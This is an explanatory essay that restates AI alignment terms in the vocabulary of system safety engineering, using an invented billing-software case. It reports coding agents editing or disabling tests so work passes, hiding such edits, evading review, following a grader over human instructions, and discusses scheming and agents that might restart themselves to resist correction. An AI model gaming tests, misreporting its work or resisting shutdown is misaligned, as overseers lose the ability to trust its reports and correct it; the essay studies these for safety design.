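# System safety engineering as an alternative vocabulary for AI alignment

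## Two ways of describing unwanted AI behaviour

System safety engineering is the discipline of identifying how a whole system could cause harm, and of designing, operating and managing the system to prevent it. Engineers developed it for missiles, aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works, where a single accident can kill many people. AI alignment research, a much younger field, studies how far an AI system pursues the goals its designers or users want, or follows their intentions. Both fields deal with machines that do things nobody wanted, but they use different words for it, and people who think in different words tend to ask different questions and propose different repairs.

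### One event, described twice

Suppose a company sells billing software that fails three automated tests because it rounds some amounts wrongly. A developer asks a coding agent (an AI system that reads, writes and runs code by itself) to make the failing tests pass. The agent changes the expected amounts in the test files to match what the software produces. Every test now passes, but the software still rounds wrongly. The company ships the release, and customers get wrong bills.

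The company is invented, but the behaviour has been documented in real coding agents. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, lists it as "test-oracle tampering", which means changing the tests, assertions or expected outputs used to judge whether code is correct. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe evasion of monitoring or review in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some of those agents reasoned that they should not disable tests, then quietly disabled them.

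Crude edits of this sort may be less common than subtler shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 hard, well-posed programming problems and left the test files editable. Two of the agents never altered a test file. The third did so once, though it also deleted test files in 3.4% of its attempts, apparently to tidy up. Subtler shortcuts were far more common for one agent, Claude Code, which in 20.7% of its attempts wrote a program that worked for many of the test cases but did not solve the general problem. These were 2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

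An alignment researcher looking at the billing case wants to know what the agent was trying to do. *Why do models task game*, a post on an alignment research forum, gives three rival explanations for such behaviour: a real misaligned tendency, a crude heuristic, or a mistaken attempt to do what the user meant. The edited file looks the same under all three. To distinguish them, the researcher reads the agent's reasoning notes, checks whether its closing summary mentioned the edit, or runs the task again with different instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces mid-2025 results from the evaluator METR, which varied the instructions in this way. The rate of cheating was 80% under the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. These rates are hard to explain as mistaken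 attempts to do what the user meant.

Rogero also describes an experiment that tests the question more directly. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, trained OpenAI's model o3 to hold beliefs about what its users, its developers and its automated grader each wanted, then gave it human instructions that conflicted with what the grader wanted. The model followed the grader, and did so more as training went on. If the billing agent has the same problem, the solution is to change how its developers train it.

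A safety engineer starts instead with the wrong bills and asks what let defective software reach customers. The agent had permission to write to the test files. The release process treated passing tests as sufficient. Nobody reviewed changes to the tests separately from changes to the program. The manager who approved the release believed the program worked because the manager's only feedback came from tests the agent had altered. These findings don't depend on the agent's aims, and would be the same if a hurried contractor had edited the tests. Repairs include locking the test files and keeping a second set of tests that the agent cannot access.

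The two enquiries can reach opposite verdicts on the same run. Gabor and colleagues held back some tests for each problem, and their results contain cases of both sorts:

- Google's Gemini CLI altered the testing script once, which Gabor and colleagues count as cheating. The program it submitted was correct anyway, so no user would have suffered.
- Claude Code three times submitted a program that relied on a shortcut and still passed every test, visible and hidden, without solving the general problem.
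- Two of Claude Code's legitimate attempts passed every visible test and then failed a hidden one.

An alignment researcher has most to learn from the altered script and very little from the legitimate attempts that fell short. A safety engineer has much more to learn from the shortcut and the ordinary mistake than from the altered script, because those are the two that would have put bad code in front of users.

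### The terms of alignment research

Alignment, as defined above, is the extent to which an AI system pursues the goals or follows the intentions of its designers or users. The definition doesn't specify whose goals count, or whether the standard is an instruction or the intention behind it. In the billing case the two differed, because the developer asked for passing tests but wanted a working program. Anyone who claims that a model is aligned has to say whose goals and which standard they mean.

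Specification gaming occurs when an AI system satisfies its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. It happens because the stated objective is usually a proxy for what they want, as passing tests is a proxy for working code. Rogero's early examples include a boat in a racing game that circled to collect powerups and never completed the course. When the objective is a training reward, researchers call this reward hacking, although many, including Gabor and colleagues, now use that term for gaming any score.

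An AI system is scheming when it hides aims that conflict with its developers' aims and acts on them strategically. Deceptive alignment is a form of scheming in which the system pretends to be aligned. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses a looser definition, "covert misalignment", where covert means concealed from human oversight. An agent that edits the tests and reports the edit in its summary is not scheming under either definition. An agent that conceals the edit could meet the looser definition, but it meets the stricter one only if the concealment serves a conflicting aim, and a single hidden edit is weak evidence of such an aim.

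Oversight is how people, often with the help of other AI systems, watch what an AI system does, judge it and step in. AI systems can game oversight too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that training a model on an evaluator's approval makes the evaluator the new target of optimisation. Extending effective oversight to superhuman systems is still an open problem.

Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. A European Union code of practice describes the corresponding danger as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Corrigibility is a property of the model, whereas people's ability to shut it down also depends on working switches and on somebody with the authority to use them.

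### The terms of system safety engineering

For a long time, industries learned about danger mainly from accidents. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) gives the example of high-pressure steam engines in the nineteenth century. Their boilers kept exploding because engineers understood the engine much better than how pressure built up in the boiler, and adding safety devices did not help until they understood both. After the Second World War, engineers faced systems too complex to learn about through accidents alone, and they took up systems theory, which treats a system as a whole and studies properties that arise from how its parts interact. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) traces the theory's first engineering uses to the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. The field has since spread well beyond hardware, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins,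 Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes human factors, organisational culture and the construction of safety arguments among its subjects.

A loss is an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas count death, injury, a failed mission, leaked information and a ruined reputation as losses. In the billing company's case, customers lose money and the company probably loses some customers. A hazard is roughly a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings.

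*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and what chance there is of avoiding or limiting the harm. The last factor is easy to forget with software. For example, a wrong bill that the customer can spot and dispute carries less risk than an equally wrong one that nobody checks.

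Engineers distinguish between errors, faults and failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows an international vocabulary for systems and software engineering, while noting that standards disagree about these words. An error is a human action, or a state of the system, that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the form the error takes in the software. A failure is the system's inability to perform a required function within its specified limits. In the billing program, a programmer misunderstands the rounding rule (error) and writes a wrong line of code (fault). Months later, an amount triggers that line and the program prints a wrong bill (failure).

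Reliability is the probability that a part or system meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Whether something counts as a failure therefore depends on the specification. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance.

### Three wordings of "hazard"

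"Hazard" is the hardest term to use when restating an alignment claim in safety terms, because reputable sources define it in ways that classify the same AI system differently.

| Source | What a hazard is | Is a misaligned model a hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | A "potential source of harm" | Yes |
| Leveson and Thomas | A system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings | Usually no; it is a cause of hazards |
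| Khlaaf | A condition that can result in a system producing harm or undesirable effects | Yes, if the misalignment can lead to harm |

Under Guide 51's wording, a source of harm can be an object, so a bottle of acid is a hazard, and so is a coding agent that games its tests. This label is correct but of little use to an analyst, because the guide accepts that all products include hazards, and a well-meaning coding agent that sometimes makes mistakes would also qualify.

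The handbook defines a hazard much more strictly. A hazard must be a state of the whole system, lead to a loss in some worst case, and be something the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" fails the last condition because aircraft are meant to fly. "Brake failure" fails the first because it describes a component. Leveson and Thomas class it as a possible cause of a hazard, such as an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. This distinction has a practical purpose, since an analyst who lists "brake failure" as the hazard will look for ways that brakes fail and may never consider a wet runway or a confused pilot.

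A misaligned model, like faulty brakes, is a cause of a hazard. In the billing case, the hazard would be something like "the company releases billing software that computes wrong amounts". The agent's misalignment is one cause, and a careless reviewer and tests that never covered rounding are others. An analyst who wrote "the agent is misaligned" as the hazard could easily miss the reviewer and the tests.

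Leveson and Thomas say that analysts choose where to draw the boundary of the system. If a laboratory drew it tightly around a model and its training, "the model pursues goals its developers do not want" could arguably describe a system state. The wording would still be poor by the handbook's standards. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep words like "unsafe" and "unintended" out of hazards because they do not specify the condition to prevent, and "misaligned" has the same defect.

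Khlaaf's wording falls in between. Under it, a hazard must be a condition, not an object, but it need not be a condition of the whole system or be stated for the worst case. Khlaaf's example is a language model that produces biased text which disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. By the same reasoning, "the agent alters tests to make them pass" would also count as a hazard, since altering tests can lead to harm.

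Specialists add further variants. Feakins and colleagues treat deceptive alignment as a "hazardous event", which Guide 51 defines as an event that can cause harm. The term fits a little awkwardly because deceptive alignment is a lasting trait of a model, not something that happens at a particular moment. It would better suit the moment when the model acts on its hidden aims. Readers therefore need to know which definition a writer is using before they agree or disagree that misalignment "is a hazard".

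### Failed parts or inadequate control

Safety engineers also disagree about what accidents are. The older school attributes them to failed parts. In the handbook's illustration, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal ruptures at operating pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers prevent such accidents by breaking the chain of events, such as with better metal or a barrier around the tank. If they know how often each link fails, they can multiply the probabilities along the chain. Failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences upward, comes from this school.

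Describing unwanted behaviour as a component failure suggests making the parts more reliable, but Leveson uses the example of a pressurised water tank to show that this can make accidents more harmful. A stronger tank ruptures less often, so it is more reliable, but when it does rupture, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause more damage. If ruptures became half as frequent but each did three times the damage, the expected damage would rise by half.

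A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it makes its product consistently while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. Conversely, human operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a prescribed procedure that did not suit the situation, which was safe but, strictly speaking, unreliable behaviour.

The newer school explains accidents by inadequate control. In its best-known version, Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), accidents happen when a system does not adequately enforce a safety constraint, a condition it must meet to prevent a hazard. The standard illustration is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, sensors in the legs produced spurious signals, as engineers knew such sensors would. Following its requirements, the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the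 surface. *Engineering a Safer World* attributes the loss to designers who had not accounted for the interaction between the legs and the software. Both had worked, so making either more reliable would not have saved the craft.

Leveson and Thomas keep the older school's chains of failures as a special case of inadequate control. They report that in comparisons their own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), found every accident scenario that the older techniques found and many more, at lower cost. Because they developed the method, this claim deserves some discount. Their objection to multiplying failure probabilities is stronger. The calculation makes sense if parts fail at random and more or less independently, but software does not fail at random. Given the same input in the same state, a wrong rounding rule produces the same error every time.

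The billing case is much like the lander. If the agent's requirement was "make the failing tests pass", the agent met it, the test runner ran the tests correctly, and the release process released a version that passed them, so no part failed. If the requirement was instead "repair the program and leave the tests alone", the same edit was an ordinary component failure. Whether the agent failed depends on one sentence in a prompt. Requirements for AI agents are often about that long, which is a reason to be wary of the word "failure" when describing them. The question of control remains under either wording, because nothing stopped the agent from rewriting the evidence the manager relied on.

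The strengthened tank has a counterpart in software. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from data parsers to operating-system kernels, and compared their results on tests they could see with their results on tests they could not. The pass rate on visible tests was uniform, but the gap between visible and hidden results widened as the tasks grew more complex. The agents were reliable throughout by the stated requirement, so a manager who watched only the visible tests would have missed this gap, which was largest for the most complex software.

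## Whether an alignment claim is a claim about safety

Restating "this model is aligned" in safety-engineering terms requires first deciding what kind of claim it is. It could describe what developers want from the model, what the model is trying to do, or how likely people are to come to harm when using it. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

### Requirements and safety

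Khlaaf, writing in 2023 for the security firm Trail of Bits, argued that AI developers had mixed up two things that engineers keep apart. Khlaaf starts from a published definition of value alignment, under which developers should design AI systems whose goals and behaviour reliably match human values. In engineering, a system requirement is a statement of what people want from a system. What people want depends on their values, so Khlaaf concludes that value alignment is one kind of system requirement.

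Safety engineers look for the harm that a system could do to people, property or the natural environment even when it meets its requirements. The harm might come from the system's purpose, or from something that goes wrong in carrying it out. Developers who treat alignment as safety therefore "abdicate safety", in Khlaaf's words, because they show that the system does what they intended but never look for the harm that their intentions could cause.

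Khlaaf illustrates the distinction with two requirements for an automated car. The system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

These requirements can conflict, as an invented example shows. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 15 metres per second and needs to move left. In the left lane, 10 metres behind, another car is approaching at a legal 20 metres per second. To avoid a collision, the other driver has to slow by 5 metres per second before the gap closes. The required braking is the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap, which is 25 ÷ 20, or 1.25 metres per second squared. That is within the limit, so the automated car may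 move over. But if the other driver takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 5 metres and the required braking doubles to 2.5 metres per second squared. That is over the limit, so the automated car has to stay in its lane, even if it misses the turn.

A car that moves over anyway meets its system requirement but breaks its safety requirement. A developer who tested only whether cars reached the correct lane would score it above the car that waited.

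Nobody could derive the limit of 2 metres per second squared from the wish to turn left. As Khlaaf describes the process, engineers identify the hazards, decide how much risk is tolerable, add safety functions where the risk is higher than that, and decide how dependable each function must be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces a four-level scale of dependability, on which a function at the second level may fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100 of the times it is needed. Alignment has no equivalent scale. Krueger (2026) writes in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that the real question is how aligned is aligned enough, and that nobody knows the answer.

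The car's safety requirement, the braking limit, protects only road users who keep to the speed limit, so the car could cut in front of a speeding driver and cause a crash while meeting both requirements. Safety requirements can have gaps like any others, and a system that meets all of them may still be unsafe. The real difference between the car's two requirements is that engineers get the lane requirement by asking what people want the car to do, and the braking limit by asking how the car could hurt someone.

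### Whether "human values" already include avoiding harm

One could reply to Khlaaf that people don't want cars to cause crashes. If human values include not hurting others, then a car that forces another driver to brake hard isn't aligned with those values, and the braking limit is part of alignment. The definition that Khlaaf quotes supports this reading, since it covers a system's behaviour as well as its goals.

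Khlaaf argues that even if developers write harm avoidance into the values, they still need risk assessments and additional oversight, because complex systems with well-meant specifications still cause harms that nobody had explored. This seems right. A car designed to value other people's safety still needs sensors that can detect the car behind and a figure for acceptable braking, which good values don't provide. Anyone who claims that a car is aligned in this broad sense would have to carry out a full hazard analysis to support the claim.

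Khlaaf's argument is weaker where it calls alignment measures "subjective at best" and classes value alignment as a requirement because it depends on subjective values. Safety depends on values too. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a system counts as safe when its risk is acceptable, and that deciding what is acceptable involves value judgements. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves give the example of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He based this limit on the size of risk people normally accept in everyday life, so it could not have come from measuring a reactor.

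Who makes the judgement matters more. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to decide which ones are acceptable. A company that declares its own model aligned with human values is both measuring the risks and deciding which ones are acceptable.

### What a system is trying to do

Many alignment researchers would answer Khlaaf by saying that they never used "aligned" to mean "safe". The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is intent-aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". His typical bad case is an AI system that works at cross purposes to humanity.

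This definition covers motives, not knowledge or skill. A human assistant who sincerely tries to help but misunderstands an instruction is still aligned in this sense, and so is a self-driving car that tries not to harm other drivers but misjudges their speed. One reason to treat motives separately is that greater ability usually reduces honest mistakes but makes a badly motivated system more dangerous.

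Khlaaf's charge of confusion does not hold against Christiano's definition of intent alignment, because both agree that an aligned system can hurt people by mistake. A system can also be intent-aligned with someone who wants to do harm, such as a fraudster, in which case the harm comes from that person's purpose.

The complaint about developers' conduct still holds if developers use "alignment" loosely, and there is some evidence that they do. Krueger, who works on existential risk from AI and does not object to the field's aims, reports that people in it often conflate alignment with safety, or assume that solving alignment would be enough. Krueger says that when companies call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them, and that they have no convincing proof. Khlaaf writes that some developers have used the involvement of people who label data or correct a model's outputs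 to claim that a system is inherently value-aligned and to overlook further safety measures. Neither writer measures how common this is.

Even "intent alignment" has more than one meaning. Krueger uses it to mean that an AI system behaves as intended, which is a claim about results, while Christiano uses it to describe what the system is trying to do. The table shows how four possible claims apply to a car that causes one crash because it misjudged another driver's speed.

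| The claim | Can it still be true after the crash? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The car tries to do what its user wants | Yes | Mistakes, and users who want harm |
| The car behaves as its developers intended | No | Harm that follows from the intention |
| The car's goals and behaviour match human values | No, if those values include avoiding harm | Whose values count |
| The car's risk is tolerable in a stated use | Yes, if such crashes are rare enough | Every other use |

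Khlaaf goes further and says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. This is correct if it means that alignment covers things besides harm, such as whether a car finds the correct lane. But evidence about alignment still belongs in a safety analysis, because a misaligned model can cause hazards, as faulty brakes can. Khlaaf and Myers West object that worries about a model's own intent involve a "speculative ascription of autonomy". That objection was easier to defend when models mostly answered questions. Transluce has since found that coding agents evaded review in real work, and the right fix depends partly on why they did it.

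### Safety as a property of a system in use

In the example of the two cars, the safety of the lane change depended on a stranger's reaction time, which no test of the automated car could reveal. Some writers generalise from cases like this and say that a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. Snover (2026), in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, compares an AI model to a hard disk and argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a disk is safe, because the answer depends on what people build with it. A hospital that keeps its only copy of patient records on one disk has an unsafe system, but it could use the same disk safely if it copied the records across three distant data centres. Snover also describes an AI model that is harmless, however clever it is, when it can answer only "hot dog" or "not hot dog". The same model would be dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency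 room with no doctor to check them.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call safety an emergent property, meaning that people can describe it fairly simply for a whole system but not for its individual parts. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed although its parts all worked. A model's scores on alignment or bias benchmarks describe one part of a system, and Kroll and colleagues consider good scores necessary but not sufficient for safety. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX as a case where evidence from one system misled people about another. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker, but the passenger jet's version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

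Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply the same idea to misuse. The malicious part of a phishing email is the attachment or web page it leads to, which the model that writes the text has no access to. So developers could prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

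They claim less than their title suggests. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The spread of AI agents since 2024 weakens the argument further. An agent that builds the fake login page and sends the emails can see most of the fraud, so it is much better able to recognise it and refuse.

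Real incidents support the broader point that harm has several sources. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children, lists weaknesses that can combine to produce severe harm: age checks that children can bypass, recommendation systems tuned to hold attention, persuasive chatbot designs, and no procedure for a child in crisis. Better model training might make the chatbot less persuasive, but it would not stop children from bypassing the age checks.

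Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. This is sensible advice about where to make repairs, and it is compatible with the view that safety belongs to the system, because engineers often make a system safer by improving one part.

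### Models that could do harm almost anywhere

A more serious objection is that a model with enough capability and bad enough aims could cause heavy losses in almost any setting where it was useful. Snover's classifier is harmless because it can give only two answers, but most people who pay for a powerful model want it to write and run software, send messages and manage accounts. A model could use any of these permissions to do damage.

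Snover argues that the risk from a model changes with its setting, even if the model stays the same. The objection is that some models would be too risky in nearly every setting that anyone would choose. These claims can both be true. Whether nitroglycerine hurts anybody depends on how people store and handle it, but "nitroglycerine is unsafe" is still a fair summary because so few ways of handling it are acceptable.

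Developers also have to make decisions about a model before they know the settings in which it will be used. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, lets strangers choose the setting. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposed AI rules do not address the realities of creating powerful AI safely. A model can do damage while its developers are still building and testing it, before there is any product to assess.

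Khlaaf proposes assessing one use at a time. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Developers of general-purpose models should likewise state an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and assess the risks of each intended application. This is useful for a hospital or a bank that controls how its staff use a model, but it does much less to address the risks from people who download a model and ignore its intended uses.

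*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, offers a partial answer to the objection. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This constrains the whole system, but checking it requires measuring the model. If no available safeguards were adequate for a model, the constraint would rule out deploying it. An analyst can therefore treat safety as a property of systems and still conclude that nobody should deploy a certain model.

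### How "safety" has widened

Khlaaf and Snover use "safety" roughly as safety engineers do, but in AI the word now covers much more. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that there is no consensus on which research topics belong to the field. Fearnley and Habli explain the spread as "concept creep", a psychologist's term for the gradual widening of what harm-related words mean. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and intentional aggression by a more powerful child. It later included single incidents, and exclusion among adults at work.

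Fearnley and Habli start from a definition common in industry, that a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that writers on AI have stretched it to cover new kinds of harm and milder harm. The new kinds are existential risk and systemic injustices, such as biased hiring or damage to democratic institutions. As for milder harm, safety engineers traditionally counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, but AI researchers and regulators increasingly include effects on mood and emotional wellbeing.

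Fearnley and Habli's evidence consists of quotations from government documents, research papers and advocacy groups. It shows that the wider uses exist, but not how common they are. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Leveson and Thomas already count leaked information and a ruined reputation as losses, and Snover learned at a workshop on STAMP that a loss is anything that would anger a stakeholder. By that standard, much of the creep is normal practice. Existential risk is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, because human extinction would be loss of life on the largest possible scale. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the lasting loss of human agency, which the baseline does not cover.

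Feakins and colleagues observe that some definitions of misalignment leave out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Under such a definition, a developer could truthfully report no misalignment even if the model was harming some users' mental health.

Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is good or bad overall, but they describe two benefits. It encourages risk assessors to look beyond data and model design to people and institutions. It also pushes people who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) to spell out which harms they cover and whose risk they have reduced.

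One drawback is conflict within the field. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making America's workplace safety regulator responsible for handling discrimination and retraining workers who lose their jobs. Others object to the emphasis on existential risk, and some researchers who work on safe AI do not want to be associated with the movements behind it.

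Another problem is "safetywashing", which means presenting improvements in a model's general abilities as improvements in safety. A vague definition of "safety" makes this easier. If the definition includes giving accurate answers, almost any better model counts as safer, even if it is also better at helping criminals.

### What hazard terms may leave out

Treating injustice as a safety problem also carries a risk. Engineers will describe it in their own terms, and ratings of severity and likelihood may leave out part of what makes a harm wrong.

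Khlaaf's worked example of a biased language model shows how this could happen. Khlaaf rates the hazard "Critical" for severity and "Occasional" for likelihood, a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. A "Critical" rating covers discrimination that may injure several people physically or mentally, and errors with serious consequences for many. Text that demeaned people without injuring anyone would get a lower severity rating, if it got one at all, even though demeaning people can be wrong in itself. The two ratings also don't record who suffers the harm, or whether the same group has suffered it repeatedly.

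Judging a risk acceptable can hide the same information. Most pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are far less accurate on darker skin. Kroll and colleagues report that earlier studies considered the error acceptable, and that the US regulator did not issue a formal alert until 2021.

Safety engineers can avoid some of this by choosing their losses carefully. Kroll and colleagues describe an American healthcare model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers worried about bias but still missed the problem. A model that worked well on average might have passed an analysis that listed only "patients come to harm" as a loss. Listing "patients with equal needs get unequal care" would have given the analyst a reason to check whether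 spending was a fair measure of need.

This remedy depends on who helps write the list. Kroll and colleagues cite a study of American AI companies, which found that the companies usually consult outsiders late, mostly about commercial concerns, and rarely include people who do not use a product but are affected by it.

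## Translating alignment terms one by one

After settling what kind of claim "this model is aligned" is, a writer must still translate the individual terms. The table pairs ten of them with their nearest equivalents in safety engineering. A match is "close" if a safety engineer could use the equivalent with little loss of meaning, and "partial" if a reader who took the equivalent literally would miss something important.

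| Alignment term | Nearest safety-engineering term | Verdict | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Requirements validation | Close | The objective may be a learned model that nobody can read |
| Specification gaming | Flawed requirement | Partial | Training tends to find the flaw |
| Goal misgeneralization | Behaviour outside the operational design domain | Partial | The system stays competent, and nobody may know where the boundary is |
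| Corrigibility | Safe state or emergency stop | Partial | Whether the system itself accepts correction |
| Scalable oversight | Adequate feedback to a controller | Partial | Feedback that is accurate but too hard to judge |
| Model evaluation | Analysis of a safety element out of context | Partial | The huge range of possible uses |
| Trustworthiness argument | Safety of the intended function | Partial | The work of showing that the model behaves as intended at all |
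| Threat model | Hazardous event | Partial | The steps before and after the event |
| Dangerous-capability threshold | Particular risk | Partial | The trigger for extra safeguards |
| Scheming | Insider threat, a term from security | None | The system's aims and its efforts to hide them |

### Objectives and requirements

Outer alignment is the match between the objective that developers train a system on and what they want from it. Safety engineers check for a very similar match when they validate requirements, asking whether a product that met every listed requirement would be the product people need. In both vocabularies, the billing agent's problem is that passing tests is a poor proxy for producing correct bills.

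Engineers write requirements in sentences, which a pilot or a nurse can read and dispute. AI developers often can't write theirs this way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that some of what users want has no simple formal statement, so developers may have to learn the specification from data. The learned specification is itself a model, so people can't read through it to find a missing requirement and can only test it on examples. The proposal also assumes that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, which is what validation would have to establish.

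"Flawed requirement" is the obvious translation of specification gaming, and it fits the Mars Polar Lander well. The lander's software ran into the flaw by accident, however, whereas training by trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and exploiting a flaw is often the easiest way to score well. A gap that an ordinary program would hit once in ten years can therefore become an AI system's normal behaviour, so engineers who use this translation should not assume that a rare gap will stay rare.

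### General causes and specific failure modes

Writers on AI often call reward hacking a "failure mode". For example, *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) lists five failure modes from a well-known research agenda: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable supervision, safe exploration and distributional shift (a change in conditions between training and use). Scalable supervision and safe exploration are developers' goals, not failures of any kind.

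McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, classify these problems differently in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They liken reward hacking and distributional shift to the "physics of failure", the general ways in which failures come about. In the tank accident described earlier, corrosion is the general cause, and the failure mode is that the tank ruptures at operating pressure. In the billing case, reward hacking corresponds to the corrosion, and the failure mode is that the agent overwrites the expected amounts in the test files. An engineer can trace the effects of that failure mode and lock the files, but can't tell what to lock from the term "reward hacking" alone.

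McDermid and colleagues call such general causes "deviation classes", adapting a term from hazard and operability studies (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant and asks what would happen if a flow stopped, grew too large or carried the wrong substance. A deviation class should prompt equally concrete questions about a particular use of an AI system. For a self-driving car that moves from French roads to German ones, "distributional shift" becomes a list of things to check. Does Germany have road signs that France lacks? Do the shared signs mean the same thing? Are they the same size, so that the car can detect them from the same distance?

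The York engineers admit that this idea is speculative. "Deviation" works for a pump because everyone knows what flow it should deliver, but with a general-purpose model, somebody first has to specify what the model should do.

### Goals that match only in training

Inner alignment is the match between the objective developers trained a system on and the goal the system pursues. This match can fail through goal misgeneralization, in which the system learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training but diverges from it elsewhere. If the billing agent's developers had trained it only on projects with correct, locked tests, "write correct programs" and "make the tests pass" would have led to the same behaviour every time, so the training results could not have shown which goal the agent had learned. At the billing company, where the agent can edit the tests, the two goals lead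 to different actions.

A safety engineer might say that the agent had left its operational design domain. In Khlaaf's example, an automated car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. Listing the conditions for safe operation helps for the agent too, but people can list only the conditions they have thought of. "The test files are locked" would be listed only if someone already suspected that it mattered.

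The translation can also lead people to look for the wrong symptoms. Outside its domain, a system usually gets worse at its job. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) found that the performance of the models it tested fell gradually as their inputs became less like their training data. An agent with the wrong goal may not get worse at anything. It could edit the test files skillfully, and an operator watching for clumsy mistakes would see none.

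### Stopping and supervising a system

Engineers give dangerous machines a safe state, in which the machine cannot do harm, and often an emergency stop that puts it there. Corrigibility serves much the same purpose. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the most important safeguard for a humanoid factory robot may be the ability to disable its autonomy before maintenance starts.

An emergency stop acts on a machine from outside. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the part of the safety function that reacts to danger is a pair of electromechanical switches. Engineers can estimate how often the switches will fail from how many cycles they last, what share of their failures are dangerous, and how long they stay in service. Corrigibility concerns whether the system itself accepts being stopped or corrected. The robot can't resist a switch that cuts its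 power, but a software agent that controls its own cloud account might be able to restart itself.

Barrett and colleagues list several reasons an AI system might ignore a command. It might have different goals from its operators, or weigh the same goals differently. It might also realise that obeying would put the system it manages in a hazardous state. In the last case, the AI would be acting safely but not corrigibly, like the human operators who have prevented accidents by ignoring a bad procedure. Developers may still want it to obey, because the people giving the command may be unable to tell in time whether its judgement is sound.

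Anyone who translates corrigibility as "safe state" at least has to specify that state, which can also be hard. Cutting the power makes a saw safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave doctors with no usable copy. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) distinguishes how likely a system is to fail from whether it can fail safely, and finds that AI safety research concentrated on the likelihood of failure.

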